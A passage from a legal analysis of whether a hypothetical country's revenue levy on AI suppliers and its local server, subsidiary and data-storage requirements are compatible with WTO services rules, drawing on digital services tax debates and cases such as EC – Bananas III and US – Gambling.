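Jose mentions a more radical doubt about whether any government could collect duties on transmissions at the border. In practice, it might have to tax the consumption of digital services or the revenue from them, which she suggests would take the charge outside WTO rules. Her practical point is persuasive, but her legal one goes too far. The GATS applies to taxes that affect trade in services, so it would still cover an internal tax that escaped the ban on duties.

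Whether the charge counts as a customs duty would therefore matter most where Country A has made the fewest trade commitments. A foreign-only tax on access to models would face a national treatment claim whether or not it was also a duty. But Country A has made no national treatment commitment for diagnoses and legal advice supplied from abroad, on which foreigners would pay $16 million. The ban on duties might be a challenger's only argument against a foreign-only charge on those services.

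### Direct taxes

If the charge is an internal tax, it matters whether the tax is direct, because GATS has an exception for direct taxes. Article XIV(d), in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, lets a member depart from national treatment if the difference in treatment is "aimed at ensuring the equitable or effective imposition or ..." on foreign services or suppliers. This test is easier to meet than the one in the exceptions for public morals and health, which require a measure to be "necessary". The article's opening clause still applies, so the measure must not be arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

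A footnote gives examples, such as special rules for non-residents that ensure a government can collect tax in its territory or that prevent avoidance. A rule that foreign AI companies appoint a local tax agent would fit easily. Country A's $1 billion revenue threshold would not, because it determines who owes the levy and does not help collect it. The list is not exhaustive, but the government would have to explain how exempting smaller companies makes the taxation of foreigners fairer or more effective. Such thresholds may also treat like suppliers unequally, as *Digital Services Taxes and WTO Law* argues in a study of Italy's tax.

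All of this matters only if the levy is a direct tax. The WTO's services treaty defines direct taxes as taxes on total income, total capital or "elements of income or of capital", and the dispute is over whether gross revenue counts. A government could argue that income calculations start from revenue, and that countries' income tax laws already tax some payments to foreigners, such as royalties, on the gross amount. It could also cite the treaty footnote under which tax terms are defined by the domestic law of the country imposing the measure.

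The other side has the better argument. A gross-revenue levy ignores costs, so a company can owe it without having any income. The foreign developer in the illustration earns $150 million in Country A and owes $3 million. If it makes a 30% profit on those sales, the levy takes about 7% of the profit. At a 5% margin, the levy takes 40%, and if the developer loses money, it still owes $3 million. The footnote lets a government use its own tax concepts, but it probably doesn't let it escape the treaty's definition by renaming a sales charge.

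The history of digital services taxes also makes it harder to claim that such a charge is an income tax. *Taxing data when the United States disagrees* recounts that the early adopters designed these taxes to fall outside the income tax system, to avoid conflicts with tax treaties. A government that has told its treaty partners that its charge is not an income tax will struggle to argue the opposite before a WTO panel. In *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) also find that countries import fewer digital services after adopting such taxes. They read this as a sign that suppliers pass the cost on to customers, as with a tax on consumption. No WTO panel has ruled on a digital services tax, so the question remains open.

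### When a tax treaty blocks the claim

A tax treaty can stop a challenge before a panel considers any defence. Under GATS Article XXII:3, a member may not bring a national treatment claim against a measure that "falls within the scope" of a double taxation agreement between the two countries, which divides the right to tax so that both don't tax the same income. If the countries disagree about the scope, either can take the matter to the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, which must send it to binding arbitration. If the tax treaty already existed when the WTO Agreement took effect in 1995, the matter can go to the Council only if both countries consent. The text does not cover what happens if one refuses.

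*Direct Taxes and the GATS* notes that the wording is ambiguous and that no case law clarifies it. France's digital services tax shows the difficulty. Tax Foundation, a US research group, concluded that it was most likely not a "tax covered" by the main tax treaties, but that challengers could still use those treaties' non-discrimination clause. Such clauses often extend to taxes of every kind. A government defending a levy could therefore argue that if the clause applies to the levy, the levy is within the treaty's scope and the national treatment claim is barred. A challenger would answer that "scope" refers to the taxes listed as covered, and neither reading is obviously wrong.

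The bar has limits in any case. It does not stop claims about market access or most-favoured-nation treatment, and it only binds countries that have a tax treaty with each other. (Where a tax treaty itself causes a government to treat two trading partners differently, Article XIV(e) provides a separate defence.)

Country A might defeat the trade claim with this argument, only to find that its tax treaties forbid it to collect the levy. The GATS definition of direct taxes closely follows the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's model tax treaty, so a levy that meets the definition will be hard to keep outside real tax treaties. As Hebous and colleagues explain, those treaties generally prevent a country from taxing a foreign company's business profits unless the company has a sufficient physical presence there. A developer that serves Country A entirely from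 abroad has no such presence.

### Fees that follow the regulator's costs

For goods, GATT Article VIII explicitly limits import fees to the approximate cost of the services rendered and forbids governments to use them to raise revenue. In *United States – Customs User Fee* (1988), a GATT panel applied this rule to a US customs processing fee charged as a percentage of a shipment's value. The panel found that the fee had to reflect the cost of processing the individual importer's goods. It found that an uncapped percentage could not do this, because an expensive shipment need not take longer to process than a cheap one.

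The GATS has no equivalent article. About 70 members have filled part of the gap with disciplines on domestic regulation, which they agreed in 2021 and have been adding to their schedules as additional commitments. In the sectors these members have opened, their authorisation fees must be reasonable and transparent and must not in themselves restrict the supply of the service. The disciplines set no formula for a reasonable fee, but the cost of handling an application is the obvious measure.

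The disciplines cover fees for permission to supply a service, which leaves out many charges on companies already in the market. The laboratory test in part (c) of Country A's law is a step towards permission, so the disciplines would probably apply to any fee the authorities charged for it. They apply less clearly to an annual charge on revenue. New York's charge under the RAISE Act falls between the two, because paying it is also a condition of deployment.

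Calling a charge a fee does not exempt it from the other rules. The GATS has no exception for fees, and a fee that exactly covered the regulator's costs could still discriminate. But a close match between the charge and those costs is evidence for a government's account of what the charge is for.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a fee of this kind. The European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each year it recovers the estimated cost from their providers. It divides this cost mainly in proportion to each service's average monthly users, but no provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the preceding year. A provider with net income of $4 billion would therefore pay at most $2 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has objected that this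 makes profitable companies pay for loss-making ones with many users. The same problem could be serious in AI, where a developer may have a very large number of users but no profit.

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The court ruled that the Commission should have laid down its method for counting users in a delegated act, a form of general EU legislation, and not in the individual fee decisions. It left the duty to pay intact and kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedural error. The rulings don't bind a WTO panel, but they give drafters good reason to put the formula in the law, which would also help to make a fee transparent.

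By contrast, Canada's broadcasting regulator ordered some streaming services in 2024 to pay 5% of their annual Canadian revenue into funds for purposes such as Canadian programmes, music and local news. The order applied to services with at least C$25 million of that revenue and no affiliation with a Canadian broadcaster. A decision in May 2026 set a figure of 15%, but it went to review in June, so the eventual rate is uncertain.

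| | EU supervisory fee | Canadian contribution | Country A's levy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the total | The estimated cost of supervision | A percentage of revenue | A percentage of revenue |
| How companies share it | By number of users, up to a cap | By Canadian revenue | By AI revenue in Country A |
| What it pays for | Supervision of the payers | Canadian content and news | A $30m regulator, with $68m left over |

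The Canadian payments are not a regulatory fee, even though they go to funds rather than the treasury. The amount depends on what the companies earn, not on the cost of regulating them. Mensch's proposed levy on AI companies for European culture has the same structure, so its supporters could not argue that it recovers regulatory costs either.

### What Country A has created

Country A's levy is probably an internal tax on gross revenue. It applies to both domestic and foreign suppliers and depends on a year's sales, so it isn't a customs duty. Because it isn't based on profit, it is unlikely to be a direct tax.

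The government would prefer to call the charge a fee for the new safety regulator, but at 2%, only $30 million of the $98 million raised would fund the regulator. The rest has no connection to it, which undermines the fee label. A rate of about 0.61% would recover $30 million from the same companies, and the foreign developer would then owe around $918,000 instead of $3 million.

Tax treaties could affect which governments can bring a national treatment claim. Country A has fully opened its market for access to models, and foreign suppliers in that market pay $80 million of the levy. Suppose suppliers from one country pay $60 million of this, and Country A has a tax treaty with that country. If arbitrators decided that the levy fell within the treaty's scope, that country's government could not bring the claim, even though its suppliers pay the most. The governments whose suppliers pay the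 other $20 million could, provided they had no such treaty with Country A.

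## Testing an AI levy for discrimination against foreign suppliers

Country A's levy takes an average of 1.92% of foreign suppliers' AI revenue and 0.40% of domestic suppliers', although the bill does not mention nationality. If another government challenged the levy as discriminatory, a panel would first decide whether the suppliers who pay are "like" those who do not. If they are, the panel would then decide whether the levy changes the conditions of competition to the foreign suppliers' detriment. The same two steps apply to national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment.

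There is no ruling on a digital services tax (DST), so lawyers have to reason from disputes about bananas, cars and tax havens, and they reach different conclusions.

### Which suppliers are alike

The WTO Appellate Body's fullest ruling on likeness is *Argentina – Financial Services* (2016). Argentina kept a list of countries that it considered cooperative on tax, and Panama challenged its stricter treatment of suppliers from other countries. The Appellate Body explained that likeness depends on how closely services and their suppliers compete. A panel has to consider the services and the suppliers together, and a little competition may not be enough to establish likeness.

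To decide whether two services are alike, a panel can consider what each does, what customers use it for, whether customers see the two as interchangeable and which UN code covers each. In the illustration, two companies each earn $150 million a year from Country A's hospitals. If they bid for the same contracts, do the same work and lose customers to each other, a panel would probably find them alike. The case for likeness is weaker if hospitals buy the foreign developer's larger model for tasks that the domestic developer's model cannot perform.

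A challenger may not need market evidence that suppliers are "like" if a measure distinguishes between them solely by origin, because a panel may then presume likeness. India's 2020 e-commerce levy would have been a good candidate for this presumption because it applied only to non-resident companies. India abolished the levy in August 2024, according to Hebous and colleagues. Country A's thresholds apply to all suppliers, so a challenger would need market evidence.

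The presumption also applies only when origin is the sole basis for treating suppliers differently. Argentina's rules relied on a list of countries, but a country's place on the list depended on its tax cooperation, and the panel doubted that origin was the only basis for the distinction. It still found the suppliers alike without comparing them. The Appellate Body reversed that finding and the findings of breach that relied on it. It did not decide whether the suppliers were alike, so the ruling sets out a method for assessing likeness but does not show how to apply it.

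The foreign developer serves hospitals from servers abroad, while its domestic rival's servers are in the capital. A WTO panel considered a similar difference in *Canada – Autos* (2000), which Petros Mavroidis, a law professor at Columbia University, discusses in *Trade in Services* (Trade, Law and Development, 2020). Canada let certain carmakers import vehicles duty-free, on conditions that encouraged them to buy services inside Canada. Foreign companies established there could sell those services on the same terms as Canadian ones, but companies supplying them from abroad were at a disadvantage. The panel found that the services were alike wherever they came from, and that the conditions were "bound to have a discriminatory effect" against services supplied from abroad.

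The Appellate Body left slightly more room to find suppliers unlike in the Argentine case, where it said that the mode of supply might affect likeness. As Mavroidis points out, it didn't explain how. A hospital might prefer local servers because they respond faster, for example, and that preference would count as evidence that the two companies are unlike. The location of the servers alone probably would not be enough.

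### Large suppliers and small ones

Country A's best argument on likeness is that a group with worldwide revenue of $40 billion is a different kind of supplier from one with $400 million. Pirlot and Culot, in *When International Trade Law Meets Tax Policy*, accept this argument for DSTs because they think an advertisement on Facebook has a fundamentally different impact from one on a small company's website, so Facebook is not "like" smaller digital companies. They also cite a 1993 GATT secretariat note advising that tax distinctions based on objective criteria, with no link to national origin, would not normally violate national treatment. Largely for these reasons, they conclude that WTO law offers at most a weak case against DSTs, though they concede it is uncertain whether governments may distinguish between suppliers by size.

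The *Canada – Autos* panel said that suppliers of the same services should count as like suppliers for the purposes of that case. Mavroidis disagrees, because two companies can overlap in one service and differ in everything else they sell. He thinks a challenger must show more than some overlap, but that the case law leaves lawyers "in the dark" about what else is required.

Collins (2023), however, warns in *The Compatibility of Digital Services Taxes with World Trade Organization (WTO) Law* that if size alone could make suppliers unlike, it might be practically impossible to find like suppliers, and national treatment would lose much of its force. He accepts that size can matter where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, as a dating site does.

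That exception explains why the Facebook example is persuasive and why it doesn't carry over easily to AI. Advertisers on Facebook pay for its audience, so the size of the network is part of the product. A hospital renting access to a model cares instead about accuracy, price and support. A richer developer may do better on all three, but the hospital can compare them directly without knowing the developers' worldwide revenue. Country A's threshold also counts worldwide sales from every line of business, although the two companies are the same size within Country A's hospital market. If they compete for the same contracts, a panel would have good reason to find them alike.

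### Whether the levy tilts competition

The rule on indirect discrimination comes from the European Community's banana regime of the 1990s. Importers needed licences. For certain foreign bananas, the Community reserved 30% of the licences for companies that had traded in bananas from Europe or from favoured African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. It gave another share to companies that ripened the fruit, and extra licences to companies that represented European or favoured-country producers hit by hurricanes. Foreign trading companies could legally qualify, but few did.

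In *EC – Bananas III* (1997), the WTO Appellate Body upheld findings that all three arrangements broke the services rules. It held that even the most-favoured-nation duty covers indirect discrimination, although its text does not mention it. Otherwise governments could easily get round the duty with neutral-sounding rules, and more easily for services than for goods. The rules failed even though the Community argued that companies had commercial choices, since an importer could move into ripening or join forces with a ripener. Arguing that foreign developers can avoid the levy by keeping their local AI revenue below $20 million would probably not help Country A much either.

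The Community also argued that it was trying to merge national markets, protect ripeners from powerful importers and compensate storm victims. The Appellate Body held that these aims were irrelevant at this stage. Lawyers had based a test of a measure's aims on the goods treaty's general principle against using internal taxes to protect domestic production, but the services treaty has no comparable provision.

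In the Argentine case, the panel reasoned that suppliers in secretive countries had an unintended advantage because Argentina could not get their tax information. Some of Argentina's measures therefore merely put everyone on an equal footing, in the panel's view, and were not less favourable treatment. Pirlot and Culot recount that the Appellate Body rejected this reasoning and focused on the measure's own effect on competition.

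The treaty's structure supports this approach. If panels considered purpose when deciding whether there was a breach, a government could rely on aims that the treaty's exceptions do not list, and the challenger might have to disprove them.

So Country A cannot answer the discrimination claim by pointing to its safety regulator, or by using the popular argument that the levy compensates for foreign technology companies paying too little local tax. Its ministers should still be careful about what they say. Pirlot and Culot doubt that remarks to newspapers or on social media prove much, but they think judges may give weight to legislators' intentions without admitting it. Collins notes that people in France call the digital services tax the "taxe GAFA", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

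### Whether a small charge matters

A 2% levy may seem too small to change anything. Mavroidis makes this point about France's 3% tax, arguing that some of the companies that pay it dominate their markets and might keep their lead over small domestic rivals despite it.

Whether the levy discriminates depends on whether the test protects outcomes or opportunities. To keep $1 million from a hospital contract after paying the levy, the foreign developer has to charge about $1,020,400, while its exempt rival can charge $1 million. If the foreign model is far better, the hospital will pay the difference, but in a close tender the extra $20,400 could decide who wins. The developer could also hold its price and accept less profit, but it would then have less to spend on winning the next contract.

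There is evidence that companies raise their prices in response to DSTs. Hebous and colleagues report that Google adds surcharges to advertising bills in countries with DSTs, including 2% in Britain and 5% in Austria. They also cite a French forecast that consumers would bear about 55% of the tax, businesses that use the platforms about 40% and the large internet companies only about 5%. Passing the tax on to customers weakens the political case for DSTs but strengthens the trade complaint, because a surcharge from one supplier gives customers a reason to try another.

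A complainant probably does not have to prove lost sales. In the banana case, the Appellate Body relied on an earlier ruling that the rules protect the competitive relationship, not any particular volume of exports. That passage concerned the harm that follows a breach, so it does not fully answer Mavroidis, who doubts that there would be a breach. But it is hard to reconcile with a test that allows a discriminatory tax as long as the foreign supplier is strong enough to bear it.

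### What other taxes have to do with it

US companies in the DST debate also complain that they already pay corporate tax at home. Under a footnote to Article XVII, governments need not compensate foreign suppliers for disadvantages that come from being foreign, and Mavroidis suggests that home-country tax could be one of these disadvantages. That would defeat a complaint about double taxation, but it wouldn't excuse the levy, because the *Canada – Autos* panel held that the footnote does not cover measures that make a foreign supplier's position worse.

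A subtler complaint is that companies that pay corporate tax in the country can usually deduct the levy from their taxable profit, while foreign companies with no taxable presence there cannot. Pirlot and Culot calculate that, with a corporate tax rate of 25%, France's 3% tax costs a company that can deduct it 2.25% of its revenue rather than the full 3%. Cipollini (2025) argues in *The U.S. Paradox in Responding To Digital Services Taxes* that this difference may itself be less favourable treatment.

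Pirlot and Culot reply that the levy is deductible only because it is a cost. A company gets the deduction because it pays corporate tax, and the foreign company in the example pays none to France. Their view is the more convincing one, since the foreign company pays less in total to France. It would be much less convincing if the law let companies subtract the levy from the corporate tax itself. Companies with enough corporate tax to pay would then recover the whole levy, and the remaining burden would fall mainly on foreigners.

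### When size stands in for nationality

Cipollini expects a panel to find that DSTs discriminate, mainly because of their revenue thresholds. He argues that a small domestic platform and a large American one can be alike, since they may offer identical services to the same customers. The tax distinguishes between them by worldwide revenue, which is strongly correlated with nationality among digital companies. He concludes that the threshold serves as a proxy for foreign ownership.

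He makes a similar argument about exemptions. Italy taxes platforms that connect buyers with sellers but not shops that sell their own goods online, which he says favours domestic retailers. Pirlot and Culot think these are plainly different services, because platforms earn their money from sellers and shops earn theirs from shoppers. *Digital Services Taxes and WTO Law*, the study of the Italian tax, is more cautious than Cipollini's article, finding a "significant risk" of indirect discrimination and calling for a model DST law that would avoid it.

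A shorter argument for the same conclusion rests only on who pays. In *Digital Services Taxes under International Trade Law*, a post on a Georgetown University law journal's site, Speiss (2021) observes that the thresholds in Britain's tax catch only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American. She infers that the tax arguably breaches both national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment. That inference also requires showing that the companies that escape the tax are like those that pay it, because otherwise the nationality of the payers doesn't matter.

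Collins says a challenger must show that national origin is the only meaningful difference between the suppliers who pay the levy and those who do not, which is more than the case law seems to require. The Appellate Body required that only of a challenger who wants a panel to presume likeness. Other challengers can prove likeness with market evidence and then show the effect on competition, as the complainants in the banana case did.

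Pirlot and Culot answer the proxy argument by comparison with a cigarette tax. A country with no tobacco industry may tax cigarettes, even though every manufacturer that pays is foreign, because the companies' distinguishing feature is that they make cigarettes. They say a tax on large digital companies works the same way.

Country A's domestic suppliers earn $500 million from AI, and the thresholds exempt $400 million of that, so the comparison does not help Country A as it would help a country with no AI companies of its own. A closer comparison would be a cigarette tax that exempted any manufacturer with worldwide sales below $1 billion, in a country whose own manufacturers were nearly all below that line. Foreign manufacturers would have an obvious complaint, since smokers choose between the brands regardless of the manufacturer's size.

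The choice of which revenue counts toward a threshold can weaken the link between a company's nationality and whether it owes the levy. France counts only a group's worldwide revenue from the digital services it taxes, while Italy counts all worldwide revenue. Country A follows the Italian approach, so a domestic telephone company with $5 billion of ordinary revenue and $30 million of AI sales would owe $600,000 despite its small AI business. If many domestic companies were in that position, Country A could show that its threshold was based on size rather than nationality. But only $100 million of domestic revenue is subject to the levy, so Country A has little evidence for that claim.

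### How large a foreign share is enough

The banana rulings set no percentage threshold for discrimination. The Appellate Body accepted findings that "most" foreign suppliers fell into the disadvantaged category for the "vast majority" of their trade, and that European interests controlled 74 to 80% of the ripeners. The complainants supplied the evidence on market shares, and the European Community offered no figures that cast doubt on it. A government planning a levy should therefore collect its own data before a challenger does.

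A discrimination test can count all foreign groups or only those from one country. According to figures that Pirlot and Culot cite, the US government expected France's digital services tax (DST) to cover 27 groups, of which 17 were American and one was French. Foreign groups therefore made up 96% of the expected payers, and American groups 63%. The 96% figure is the starting point for national treatment, because the comparison is between France and everyone else. The American share matters for most-favoured-nation treatment.

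Foreign companies' share of the payers can be very different from their share of the tax paid. Hebous and colleagues report that 18 groups paid Britain's digital services tax for 2020–21, and that five of them paid about 90% of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that those five were foreign and the other 13 were British. A minister could truthfully say that 72% of the payers were domestic, even though foreign groups paid about 90% of the tax.

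Even the share of the money can mislead, because foreigners will pay most of any tax in a market that they dominate. Country A shows the problem:

| | Foreign suppliers | Domestic suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI revenue in A | 91% | 9% |
| Share of the levy | 98% | 2% |
| Share of their own revenue that is exempt | 4% | 80% |
| Average burden | 1.92% | 0.40% |

Country A would stress the first two rows. If it removed the thresholds and charged everyone 2%, foreign suppliers would still pay $100 million of the $110 million total, or 91%. The thresholds raise the foreign share by only seven percentage points and reduce the amount foreign suppliers pay by $4 million. Country A could add that the thresholds also exempt small foreign companies, and that at least one domestic company pays in full.

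The challenger would cite the other two rows. The thresholds exempt 80% of domestic revenue but only 4% of foreign revenue, so foreign suppliers pay on average 4.8 times as much per dollar of revenue as domestic ones. National treatment compares foreign suppliers with their domestic competitors, and a flat tax would treat both equally whatever share of it foreign suppliers paid. The $4 million that foreign suppliers save through the thresholds does not rebut the challenge, because domestic suppliers save $8 million on a tenth of the revenue.

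The challenger has the stronger case on these figures, but it would have to limit them to computer services, the only services for which Country A has promised national treatment in mode 1. That excludes the levy on finished diagnoses and legal advice. If all the exempt foreign revenue and all the domestic revenue come from computer services, foreign suppliers pay $80 million on $4.2 billion, or 1.90%, and domestic suppliers still pay 0.40%. If half of the domestic companies' exempt revenue came from legal advice instead, they would pay $2 million on $300 million of computer services, or 0.67%, which would narrow the gap but still leave it large.

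Country A might have a stronger defence if it divided the market into narrower segments. If its exempt domestic companies sold mainly simple chatbots to small shops, and the foreign companies sold mainly advanced models to banks, the averages would compare suppliers that rarely compete. The two hospital suppliers weaken this defence because they earn the same amount from the same kind of customer, yet one owes $3 million and the other owes nothing.

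One pair of like suppliers, one taxed and the other not, might not be enough for a breach. Mavroidis writes that taxing some like suppliers and not others would violate the most-favoured-nation duty, which suggests that a single pair from different foreign countries could suffice. But almost any threshold would fail that test, because there is usually a foreign company just above the line and a competitor just below it. The banana rulings looked at how most suppliers in each group fared. Country A's averages would still put it at risk under that approach.

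### Comparing one foreign country with another

The calculation for a most-favoured-nation claim again includes the $16 million that foreign suppliers pay on diagnoses and legal advice. The country whose suppliers pay $60 million on access to models could bring this claim even if a tax treaty blocked its national treatment claim.

Call it Country B, and suppose that its suppliers also pay the whole $16 million. Country C's suppliers are smaller, and half of their revenue falls below the thresholds:

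| Origin of suppliers | AI revenue in A | Revenue subject to the levy | Levy | Average burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country B | $3.8bn | $3.8bn | $76m | 2.0% |
| Country C | $400m | $200m | $4m | 1.0% |
| Other foreign countries | $800m | $800m | $16m | 2.0% |

Country B would argue that its suppliers bear twice the burden of Country C's. Collins thinks a most-favoured-nation claim against DSTs is quite likely to succeed, but says its strength depends on which foreign suppliers the challenger chooses for comparison. That choice is difficult here because Country C's suppliers are the only foreign ones to benefit, half of their revenue is subject to the levy, and suppliers from the other countries pay the same rate as Country B's. The evidence of discrimination between foreign suppliers is therefore weaker than the evidence of discrimination between foreign and domestic suppliers.

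The discrimination claim would be much stronger if Country C's companies were all just below the $1 billion threshold, or if Country A had chosen that figure after a request from Country C's government. The exception for direct taxes would not help Country A in either case, because it excuses only breaches of national treatment.

### Changing what triggers the levy

Suppose that Country A drops both revenue thresholds and keeps the 2% rate. Under one alternative, it would charge suppliers on their revenue from any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whoever trained it. Under another, it would charge only on revenue from uses that an assessor rates as high-risk. With invented figures for who would pay, the results are:

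| Trigger | Foreign revenue subject to the levy | Foreign burden | Domestic revenue subject to the levy | Domestic burden | Foreign burden as a multiple of domestic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide and local revenue | $4.8bn | 1.92% | $100m | 0.40% | 4.8 |
| Training compute | $4.5bn | 1.80% | $50m | 0.20% | 9 |
| Assessed risk | $2.0bn | 0.80% | $150m | 0.60% | 1.3 |

In this example, the compute trigger widens the gap, although it sounds more neutral because it concerns the model rather than the company's wealth. No domestic company has trained a model above the threshold, and the only one that pays the levy downloaded a foreign one and sells answers from it. The trigger might help Country A on likeness if customers regard the largest models as a separate product. But a model just below the threshold can be as good as one just above it, and where hospitals treat the two as interchangeable,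 the difference in compute would not make them unlike.

Only a few countries have companies that train models on this scale, so the compute trigger could also strengthen a most-favoured-nation claim. The trigger's main advantage would come later, if Country A had to defend the levy as a safety measure, because training compute is more closely related to a model's abilities than the owner's revenue is.

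The risk trigger changes the result more. Hospital use would count as high-risk, so the foreign developer and its domestic rival would each owe $3 million. The levy would apply to 40% of foreign revenue and 30% of domestic revenue, and the remaining gap could just reflect what each group sells. A challenger would struggle to build a case like the bananas dispute on those figures.

It is unclear how risk fits into the test for likeness. Mavroidis raises a similar issue with banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists banks that are important to the whole system, and these banks face extra rules that a small local bank does not. Whether the extra rules make the two banks unlike is uncertain. Under the Argentine ruling, regulation can count if it changes the service or what customers prefer. If hospitals would pay more for a model with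 a lower risk rating, the rating is evidence about competition. If they ignore the rating, Country A would have to make its argument about risk under the exceptions instead.

Whether the levy discriminates would also depend on who rates the models and how. If the criteria gave a worse rating to every model that runs on servers abroad, the levy would again separate suppliers largely by origin. If Country A accepted ratings only from an agency in Country B, Country C could cite an old dispute over beef, which the Appellate Body recalled in the banana case. The European Economic Community had waived its import levy on high-quality beef that came with a certificate of authenticity, but it authorised only an American agency to issue the certificates. Canadian exporters therefore could not get the waiver, and Canada won the dispute.

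## Testing local hosting, local presence and data storage rules

Part (b) of Country A's bill requires local servers and a subsidiary for AI sold to public bodies, banks and hospitals. This would cost the foreign developer more than the levy. If it had to spend an extra $12 million a year on local servers and $1 million on the subsidiary, the total would be $13 million, compared with a levy of $3 million. Its domestic rival already has its servers in the capital and would spend nothing extra. A small foreign supplier with $5 million of hospital sales would owe no levy, but the subsidiary alone would cost it a fifth of its revenue.

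Governments often put several local requirements into one law, as Country A does. A lawyer has to assess each requirement separately, because a rule about ownership is expressly prohibited, while a rule about appointing a representative may not breach any commitment.

### What governments ask for

Some rules concern only where data is kept. China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended effective January 2026, requires operators of critical information infrastructure to store in mainland China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. They may send it abroad only after a security assessment. Other storage rules require only a local copy, so they restrict trade less. A hospital that must keep a copy of its records at home can still send them to a model abroad. If the records may not leave the country, a model on a foreign server cannot process them, so the storage rule also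 limits where the AI can run.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, would combine nearly all the other forms. It would sort cloud services for the public sector into four "assurance levels". The proposal is written for cloud services, but AI models that ministries use over a network usually run on them. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) sets out most of the conditions. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* covers the requirement for an EU establishment, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) covers the citizenship criteria.

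| Level | Main local requirements it introduces |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has an establishment in the EU and keeps its infrastructure, assets and customer data there |
| 2 | Everyone who operates the service works in the EU; foreign-controlled providers must block foreign access to data and exposure to foreign sanctions |
| 3 | EU owners control the provider, and staff must meet citizenship criteria; the Commission may admit providers from recognised countries |
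| 4 | No exception for recognised countries, and no foreign control over the software |

Almost every provider selling to the public sector would need level 1. Higher levels would apply where a risk assessment found that an activity mattered to public order. According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the measure was still a proposal in mid-November, and several stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory.

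The EU AI Act's rule on representatives, which has applied since August 2025, requires much less. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the regulator's questions but does not have to host or sell anything. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule for large foreign suppliers.

American technology companies have already complained about the stricter forms of these rules. The trade association CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025), sent to the US Trade Representative, lists localisation mandates, cloud restrictions and limits on data flows among the barriers its members face.

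### The six limits in Article XVI

The market access rule in the WTO's services treaty lists its six forbidden limits in paragraphs (a) to (f).

| Paragraph | What a member may not limit | An AI rule that would breach it (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The number of suppliers | One state company has the sole right to sell medical AI |
| (b) | The total value of transactions or assets | Banks may together spend no more than $100 million a year on foreign AI |
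| (c) | The number of operations or quantity of output | Foreign servers may supply ten billion tokens a month |
| (d) | The number of people employed | An AI provider may employ no more than 50 engineers |
| (e) | The type of legal entity, including joint ventures | Only a locally incorporated subsidiary may sell AI |
| (f) | Foreign shareholding or investment | Foreigners may hold at most 49% of a cloud provider |

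Paragraphs (a) to (d) cover quotas and "economic needs tests", under which an authority admits a new supplier only if it decides the market needs one. Paragraph (a) also covers monopolies and exclusive suppliers.

A rule that suppliers must set up a subsidiary rather than a branch falls under paragraph (e), and a cap on foreign ownership falls under (f). A rule based on who controls the company, with no percentage named, fits (f) less neatly. However, the members' 1993 scheduling guidelines treat a nationality requirement for suppliers as equivalent to a quota of zero, which would bring the rule under (a).

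A requirement to appoint a representative fits none of the six, since the foreign company still supplies the service itself. Rules on local staff are also hard to fit into them. Paragraph (d) covers how many people a supplier may employ, not their location or nationality, so a challenger would do better to rely on national treatment.

No paragraph of Article XVI mentions servers, so a challenger who wants to use the article against a local-server rule has to show that the rule amounts to a quota. There is one leading case on this point.

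### A quota of zero

In *US – Gambling* (2005), Antigua and Barbuda challenged US laws that stopped its companies from taking online bets from Americans. Three federal statutes were still at issue on appeal. The Wire Act makes it a crime for a betting business to send bets, or information that helps in placing them, over a wire between states or across the border. The Travel Act covers anyone who uses the mail or "any facility" of commerce to carry on a gambling business that state law forbids. The Illegal Gambling Business Act punishes people who run, finance or own such a business, if it involves at least five people and either lasts more than 30 days or takes $2,000 in a day.

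None of these laws contains a quota, and the United States based its appeal on that. It argued that paragraphs (a) and (c) cover limits "in the form of" quotas, and that a criminal prohibition is not in that form. In its view, members had promised to avoid a short list of precisely defined limits and had kept the right to regulate in other ways.

The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed. It reasoned that zero is a quantity, so a limit of zero is numerical even if nobody writes the number down. The treaty's definitions of a monopoly and of an exclusive supplier both include arrangements that exist only "in effect", which suggested that the drafters did not care much about form. The 1993 guidelines pointed the same way, with their example of nationality requirements. For paragraph (c), the guidelines give restrictions on broadcasting time for foreign films, again without any number. The United States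 had promised unlimited market access for this service from abroad, so a ban on supplying it was a breach. (The case then turned to whether the ban protected public morals.)

The panel had gone further and held that a full mode 1 commitment covers every means of delivery, so a member that has made one may not prohibit even a single means. This finding matters more for AI. The Appellate Body never reviewed it as a principle, although it upheld conclusions that the panel had worded in those terms.

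Many lawyers think the judges were wrong. *A Gambling Paradox*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that a ban that applies to both locals and foreigners is not a quota in any ordinary sense, and that treating it as one will make governments less willing to open their markets. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, contrast services with goods. If a government banned the sale of a product regardless of its origin, a panel would normally treat the ban as internal regulation and ask whether it discriminated, whereas the same kind of ban on a service can break trade rules even if it does not discriminate.

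The criticism is persuasive, particularly for safety law, because a government that bans a dangerous AI service outright has to defend the ban even if it also stops the country's own companies from selling the service. But no later ruling has superseded the decision, so government lawyers have to account for it.

### Whether a local-server rule is a ban

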